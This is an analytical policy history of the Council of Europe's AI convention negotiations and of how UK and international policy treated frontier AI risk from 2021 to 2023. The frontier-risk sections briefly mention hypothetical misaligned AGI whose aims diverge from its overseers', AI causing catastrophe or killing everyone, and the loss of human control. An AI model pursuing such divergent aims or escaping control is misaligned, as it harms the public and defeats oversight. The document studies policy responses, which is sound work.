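The Council of the European Union's *Draft Council Decision authorising the opening of negotiations* (2022) shows that the treaty's zero draft differed from the AI Act mainly in covering national security. Under the draft decision's Option A, national security would remain the sole responsibility of each member state. Under Option B, the Commission would try to exclude national security from the treaty, so that the treaty and the AI Act had the same scope.

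The governments adopted the mandate on 21 November in the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU) 2022/2349* (2022), largely following Option A on this point. They authorised the Commission to negotiate only on matters within the EU's exclusive competence. Member states could still take part in the talks themselves, and the Commission had to report regularly to a working party of national officials. The governments named Article 114 of the EU treaty, which concerns the single market, as the legal basis.

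The Commission had already objected to these limits in a statement of 16 November, which the governments attached to the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision authorising the opening of negotiations* (2022). It wanted a mandate for everything within the EU's powers, in case the talks moved into areas that the EU shares with its members. It also argued that nobody could choose a treaty's legal basis before knowing its contents. These are sensible points, but the Commission thought the whole treaty might fall within the EU's exclusive competence, and then the first limit would have made little difference.

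The mandate arrived two days before the meeting was originally due to start. The postponement lasted seven weeks, which is not long for a treaty. The CAI finished in March 2024, about four months after its November 2023 deadline. By then EU negotiators had reached a political agreement on the AI Act, so the EU could settle its own rules before it had to commit to the treaty.

### Companies, research and a less European text

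The governments that could speak freely in September disagreed about whom the treaty should bind. Some wanted it to focus on public authorities. They argued that it should not burden innovation or duplicate existing human rights law, and they were cautious about making every provision binding.

The argument for including companies was that they develop and run many of the systems that affect people's rights. A treaty limited to public bodies would cover a government office that refuses someone a benefit, but not a private employer that refuses someone a job. The Commission also wanted rules for both public and private bodies. In *Second Meeting of the Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI)* (2022), the ICC told its members that the draft covered companies "at this stage" and promised to follow the point closely.

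Delegations also asked whether the treaty would cover research, which the draft left unclear. Article 4 applied the treaty to design, development and application, without mentioning research, but two of the duties in Article 5 covered "any research". Including research would let states deal with a dangerous project early, but it would also place legal duties on scientists over systems that might never be used outside the laboratory.

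Canada, Israel, Japan, Mexico and the United States took part as observers. The American delegation had eight members, including a lawyer from the Department of Defense. According to the Council of Europe, delegations "particularly from non-European States" wanted to agree on the overall direction before discussing details. They argued that if the treaty was to be global, it should express principles that countries outside Europe shared.

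The Council of Europe wanted many countries to join the treaty. Jan Kleijssen, one of its directors, warned the meeting that undemocratic states might otherwise set the world's standards for AI. He cited the organisation's Budapest Convention on cybercrime, which the United States, Canada and Japan had joined. But the zero draft allowed no reservations, so a country that objected to a single ban would have had to get the text changed or stay out. This gave the Council a reason to listen to objections to the stricter provisions.

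### Who could be in the room

In September, the CAI also decided that a new drafting group would write the treaty, and that only potential parties (states and the EU) could belong to it. Civil society groups and companies could attend the full meetings but not the drafting sessions. According to the ICC, the United States proposed this, and Canada and the UK supported it.

The ICC reported that the CAI had never formally approved the proposal and that the minutes wrongly presented it as agreed. But the Council of Europe's *List of Decisions* (2022), which the committee adopted on the last day of the September meeting, includes the drafting group and its restricted membership. Some delegations may not have noticed this when they adopted the list.

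Governments that favoured closed drafting wanted a smaller group and preferred to publish a description of the text only after agreeing on its main elements. Negotiators often find it easier to make concessions when outsiders are not watching. Others stressed that the process needed public trust, and observers argued that the drafters would lose useful expertise. Slovenia and Austria argued for the observers' position in January 2023, but when the UK and the EU suggested keeping the decision, every other country agreed. As a compromise, observers would receive finished sections before each full meeting and could comment in writing.

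These two interventions are the clearest evidence of what the UK did in the early talks. The British government described its position as "pragmatic pro-innovation". It sent four officials from the departments responsible for digital policy, business and foreign affairs to the September meeting. The official report does not show whether the UK was among the countries that wanted lighter duties for companies, because it does not name them, although that position would have suited British domestic policy.

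### How the 2024 convention differs

The Committee of Ministers adopted the final text on 17 May 2024, and the convention opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025) describes the convention, which is noticeably weaker than the zero draft on several of the disputed points.

| Subject | Zero draft (June 2022) | Convention (2024) |
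|---|---|---|
| Bans | Listed bans on biometrics and social scoring; further bans as a last resort | No listed bans; states assess whether they need any bans or moratoria |
| Private companies | Same scope as for public bodies | Full obligations for companies acting for public authorities; for other companies, each state can apply the obligations or take "other appropriate measures" |
| Supervision | Independent national authorities, with procedures for imposing bans | One or more independent mechanisms with the necessary powers and resources |
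| Research | Within some of the general duties | Outside the treaty until a system is available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law |
| National security | Within the treaty, with possible restrictions on individual rights | Outside the treaty, but states must still respect international human rights law |

The provisions on bans changed the most, since a state can now comply by considering whether to ban a practice and deciding not to. States must still address the risks from private companies, but they can choose how. Norway has declared that it will apply the treaty's obligations to private companies, and the EU will do so through the AI Act, while Ukraine has chosen other measures. The supervision requirements were weakened less, since the bodies responsible must still be independent and properly resourced.

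The convention is not yet in force. In late October 2026, the Dutch government's treaty database listed 21 signatories and one ratification (Overheid.nl, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*). The UK and the United States signed on the day it opened for signature, and Canada and Japan followed in February 2025. The EU ratified on 15 May 2026, after the European Parliament consented by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions (European Interest, *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

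The convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from members of the Council of Europe. The EU counts towards the five but not the three, because it is not a member. No EU state has signed separately, which fits the Commission's argument in 2022 that the treaty was a matter for the EU alone. Unless that changes, the three ratifications must come from the 15 non-EU member states that have signed, including the UK. None of them had ratified by late October.

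## How much did official policy say about frontier risk before ChatGPT?

Civilian policy papers in 2022 hardly mentioned severe harm from the most capable AI systems. The Council of Europe's negotiators, for example, spent the year arguing about surveillance, discrimination and who should be held responsible for harm. But the British government had written openly about severe harm from such systems in 2021, and the Ministry of Defence did so again in June 2022.

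### The exception

In September 2021, the UK Government said in its *National AI Strategy* that it took seriously the long-term risk of "non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence", meaning an AGI whose aims differ from those of the people it is supposed to serve. *Extreme Risks and the UK National Resilience Strategy*, from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge University, records this as the first time the government had affirmed such a view.

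Ministers put the effects of existing AI systems first. They noted that AI had gone through repeated cycles of hype since the 1950s, with the promised breakthroughs always "about 20 years away". But they also noted that concern about AI safety was not confined to the fringes of the field. They said the government therefore had to watch the technology, take the possibility of AGI seriously and steer development in a "peaceful, human-aligned direction".

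Two of the strategy's ten actions on governance followed from this. Under action 9, the Office for AI would coordinate work across government to assess long-term AI safety and risks, including finding out how much technical expertise the government had. Under action 10, the government would work with national security and defence bodies and leading researchers to learn how to "anticipate and prevent catastrophic risks". A timetable at the front of the strategy allowed six months for "horizon scanning", a systematic search for future developments, and twelve months or more for the work on catastrophic risks.

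Both actions were promises to investigate. Neither placed any duty on AI companies or had a stated budget, but they still went further than the main texts from the OECD, GPAI or the Council of Europe.

Ten months later, on 18 July 2022, ministers reported their progress in the UK Government's *National AI Strategy – AI Action Plan* (2022). The plan listed dozens of measures, from scholarships to a crop map of England. On governance, it listed a new standards hub and a transparency standard for algorithms in government. It did not mention AGI, catastrophic risks, action 9, action 10 or the horizon scanning, which had been due by about March.

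Because of the omission, an outside reader could not tell whether anyone had started the work, but it does not show that the government had dropped the subject. Ministers claimed only to have delivered "a range of commitments", and the plan was partly an advertisement for British AI. They also left out action 8, a fairly uncontroversial update to guidance on AI ethics in the public sector, and action 10 was not yet due.

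### The documents compared

| Document | On large language models | On AGI, loss of control or catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| OECD principles, May 2019 | Nothing; GPT-3 came out a year later | Nothing specific; systems should pose no "unreasonable safety risk" |
| UK Government, National AI Strategy, September 2021 | A remark that some models need costly computing and large datasets | AGI risk taken seriously; actions 9 and 10 |
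| OECD classification framework, February 2022 | GPT-3, classified as a creative-writing tool | No question about them, though one about how independently a system acts |
| Council of Europe, zero draft, June 2022 | Nothing specific; a general right to know when one is dealing with a machine | No mention of AGI or catastrophe; possible bans for "unacceptable" risks to rights, democracy or the rule of law |
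| UK Government, AI Action Plan, July 2022 | Nothing | Nothing |
| DCMS, regulation paper, July 2022 | GPT-3, Chinchilla and LaMDA named; risks of privacy breaches, harmful content and bias | One mention of long-term risks, under horizon scanning |
| GPAI, ministers' declaration, November 2022 | Nothing | Nothing |

DCMS came closest to discussing frontier AI when it admired the leading models' ability to produce "impressive multimedia" with almost no supervision. But its table of example risks listed "safety and control risks" only for self-driving cars in unfamiliar conditions, not for language models.

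In the paper, DCMS also told regulators twice to leave "hypothetical" risks alone. Both times it paired the word with "low", as if a risk nobody had yet observed must also be small. The only reference to long-term risks comes near the end, where DCMS promised to consider how to set up a horizon scanning function. The government had promised something similar in its strategy ten months earlier, so either the work had not got far or DCMS had a different function in mind.

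DCMS also worried that AI deepfakes could damage public debate and democracy. It listed, as a possible gap in the law, the need to give developers reasons to "prioritise safety and robustness". A regulator could have built on that point to address frontier risk, but DCMS did not connect it to the models it had named.

The international texts said even less about frontier risk, since GPAI's ministers had left out their own experts' warning about foundation models. The OECD added a relevant provision only in 2024, when it revised its principles to say that people should be able to override, repair or safely shut down a system that risks causing undue harm.

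### Evidence on the other side

The clearest counter-example was the Ministry of Defence's *Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2022), published five weeks before the DCMS paper. In it, the ministry twice promised to consider "extreme and even existential risks which may arise" from AI. It discussed new weapons of mass destruction, and forces that act so fast that a crisis escalates before anyone can stop it. It also feared that armies would rush unreliable systems into service, and that reduced human control over operations could lead to "spirals of violence". The ministry promised that humans would keep political control of British nuclear weapons however the country used AI, and urged other nuclear states to promise the same.

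Most of this is about commanders losing control because they can't keep up with their own machines or an enemy's. The ministry was thinking much less about the kind of lost control in the 2021 strategy, where an AGI has aims of its own. It also wrote that AI, as an enabling technology, "is not itself a threat". Its four immediate priorities were better data, a new Defence AI Centre, a responsible approach to military AI, and technology plans for project teams, none of them specifically about extreme risks.

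In the paper *The UK Defence AI Strategy*, seven safety researchers from CSER, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and the Centre for the Governance of AI, including Whittlestone and Cooke, welcomed the strategy's reference to existential risks but found it unclear how the ministry would recognise such risks in practice. They stressed that increasingly powerful systems could be dangerous through their unintended effects as well as through misuse by an enemy. They also suggested an advisory panel on extreme risks, since the people who can spot a catastrophe in advance may not be the ones who are good at managing everyday failures.

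Parliament had raised the wider problem before the ministry did. In *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021), a House of Lords committee examined how Britain plans for emergencies, with AI, biosecurity and the nuclear industry among its case studies. The committee found that official risk assessment was biased against risks that are unlikely but severe, and dealt badly with those that build up over a long time. It wanted officials to look 15 years ahead when assessing such risks.

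The government replied on 17 March 2022, in the Cabinet Office's *Government response to Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2022). The reply does not mention AI, but none of the committee's 30 recommendations was specifically about AI either. On time horizons, the government agreed to look up to five years ahead where it could, but thought that forecasts of malicious risks became too uncertain beyond two years. It said it would assess "chronic" risks, which build up over time, by a separate method.

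Under those rules, a danger that officials thought might be decades away could hardly appear in the main assessment, only as a chronic risk. This is roughly what happened to AI. According to Parallel Parliament's *Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report) Debate* (2023), when the Lords debated the report on 12 January 2023, a committee member complained that planning for "generational risks" such as AGI was inadequate, and the government's reply named AI alongside climate change as a chronic risk. ChatGPT had been public for six weeks by then, although the committee had gathered its evidence in 2020 and 2021.

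The House of Commons science and technology committee opened an inquiry into AI governance in October 2022 and asked about transparency, scrutiny and the legal framework. At a hearing in January 2023, the Oxford researcher Michael Cohen told the committee that a superhuman AI could kill everyone.

The position on the AI Act that EU governments adopted on 6 December 2022 included a new section on general-purpose AI. Developers whose general-purpose systems could be used in high-risk products would have to meet some of the requirements for those products, once the European Commission had worked out how to adapt them. National ambassadors had agreed on this text in November, before ChatGPT's release. It placed duties on the company that developed the model, which DCMS had not clearly done. But the governments wanted to protect people from faulty recruitment or credit software further down the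 supply chain, and they did not discuss catastrophe or loss of control.

### Why civilian policy left it out

DCMS and the OECD both wanted to govern uses of AI, which is probably the main reason they said little about frontier risk. DCMS thought new risks were unlikely to develop in the same way across the economy. Frontier risk doesn't fit that assumption. If a general model can help someone make a biological weapon, every product built on it may have the same flaw from the day it goes on sale, and the danger exists before any sector regulator has a product to examine. But a policy could focus on uses and still address the subject. The government's 2021 strategy defended sector-based regulation and also discussed AGI.

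Mandates also mattered, though less than one might expect. The Council of Europe's lawyers naturally wrote about human rights, but a catastrophe that killed many people would clearly engage the right to life. Article 15 of the Council's zero draft also covered harm to public health, and Article 18 would have let authorities halt the design of a system as well as its use. A state could have used these powers against a dangerous model. The obstacle was again the focus on uses, because under Article 11 states were to judge systems "in view of their concrete applications".

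The exclusion of defence had a clearer effect. GPAI and the Council of Europe could not deal with military AI, and DCMS left defence to develop its own approach. The officials most used to thinking about mass casualties therefore worked on AI separately from those writing the civilian rules. The Ministry of Defence was mainly interested in its own systems and those of hostile states. Nobody was obviously responsible for overseeing a private laboratory in London or San Francisco that trained a very capable model for commercial use.

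The models of 2022 also gave officials little reason for alarm. GPT-3 wrote fluently but made elementary mistakes, and most ministers had probably never used it. This helps explain why AGI seemed remote, but it can't explain why civilian ministers wrote less about the risks of more advanced models in 2022 than they had ten months earlier, in 2021, since models had improved in the meantime.

Political turnover is not a good explanation for July 2022 either. Nadine Dorries and Kwasi Kwarteng signed the forewords to both the 2021 strategy and the Action Plan. Dorries had taken over DCMS only a week before the strategy came out, so her predecessor's team must have prepared most of it. She may have cared less about the passages on AGI, but that is a guess. The changes of prime minister came after the DCMS paper was out.

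### Were officials right to put present harms first?

In 2022 ministers had a good case for spending limited money and parliamentary time on AI's existing harms rather than on frontier risk. Employers and lenders were already using software that could discriminate, and people who were turned down often had no practical way to challenge the result. Regulators were short of staff and expertise. Nobody had a reliable test for whether a language model was dangerous, so any rule on frontier risk would have been largely guesswork. AI researchers also had a long history of predicting breakthroughs that did not arrive on time.

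But this is an argument about priorities, and DCMS went further when it told regulators to disregard hypothetical risks. Actions 9 and 10 would have cost little and would not have taken staff away from discrimination cases. The pandemic had also just shown what can go wrong when officials rely on past experience. The House of Lords committee pointed out that the government had once projected 100 deaths from a new infectious disease. If a harm could be very large and arrive quickly, it may be too late to prepare by the time the evidence is clear.

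On balance, officials were right to begin with present harms but wrong to make so little public provision for anything else. In 2022, a small team with access to the leading models and a duty to report its findings would have been enough to start with, without a law on AGI.

### What may have happened out of sight

Published papers are a poor guide to what governments know about severe risks. The National Security Risk Assessment, which sets out the most serious risks to the UK, is not public. The peers were allowed to read a version for their inquiry but did not discuss its contents in their report. The assessment may have covered AI in 2022. In the 2021 strategy, the government had also promised that ministers would work with the security agencies on AI as "a top-level security issue", and little of that work would normally become public.

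In unpublished work, Whittlestone and colleagues had commented on drafts of the defence strategy and had been advising the ministry on the institutions and practices it would need to reduce risks from military AI. They recognised several of their recommendations in the final text. So people who worried about existential risk had access to at least one department and some influence over what it wrote.

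This means the Action Plan is not reliable evidence that nobody in government was working on the problem. But confidential work could not fully replace public policy, because AI companies could not comply with expectations they had never seen, and Parliament could not check whether the government had kept its promises.

### The turn in 2023

The White Paper of March 2023 barely brought the subject back into civilian policy. It mentioned existential risks from AGI as an example of the unlikely but high-impact risks that the government's new central functions should monitor, but it placed no new duties on developers of the largest models.

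Policy changed much more over the following months. In April 2023 the government announced a Foundation Model Taskforce with £100 million of initial funding. In May Rishi Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and the official account of the meeting referred to "existential threats". On 1 and 2 November he hosted a summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the EU signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or accidental.

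The timing suggests that ChatGPT alone did not cause the turn in policy in 2023. The White Paper appeared four months after ChatGPT and kept most of the 2022 design. OpenAI released the much more capable GPT-4 two weeks before the White Paper. In late March thousands of people, including prominent researchers, signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training more powerful systems. In May the heads of the three companies Sunak had met signed a statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. After that, ministers could discuss the subject without seeming eccentric. Sunak also wanted Britain to lead on AI safety, so the change of prime minister probably mattered more to the turn in 2023 than to the silence in 2022.

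The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute in November 2023. Its staff set out to test advanced models themselves, before and after release, for dangers such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. They could test a model without waiting for a start-up to turn it into a legal or medical adviser.
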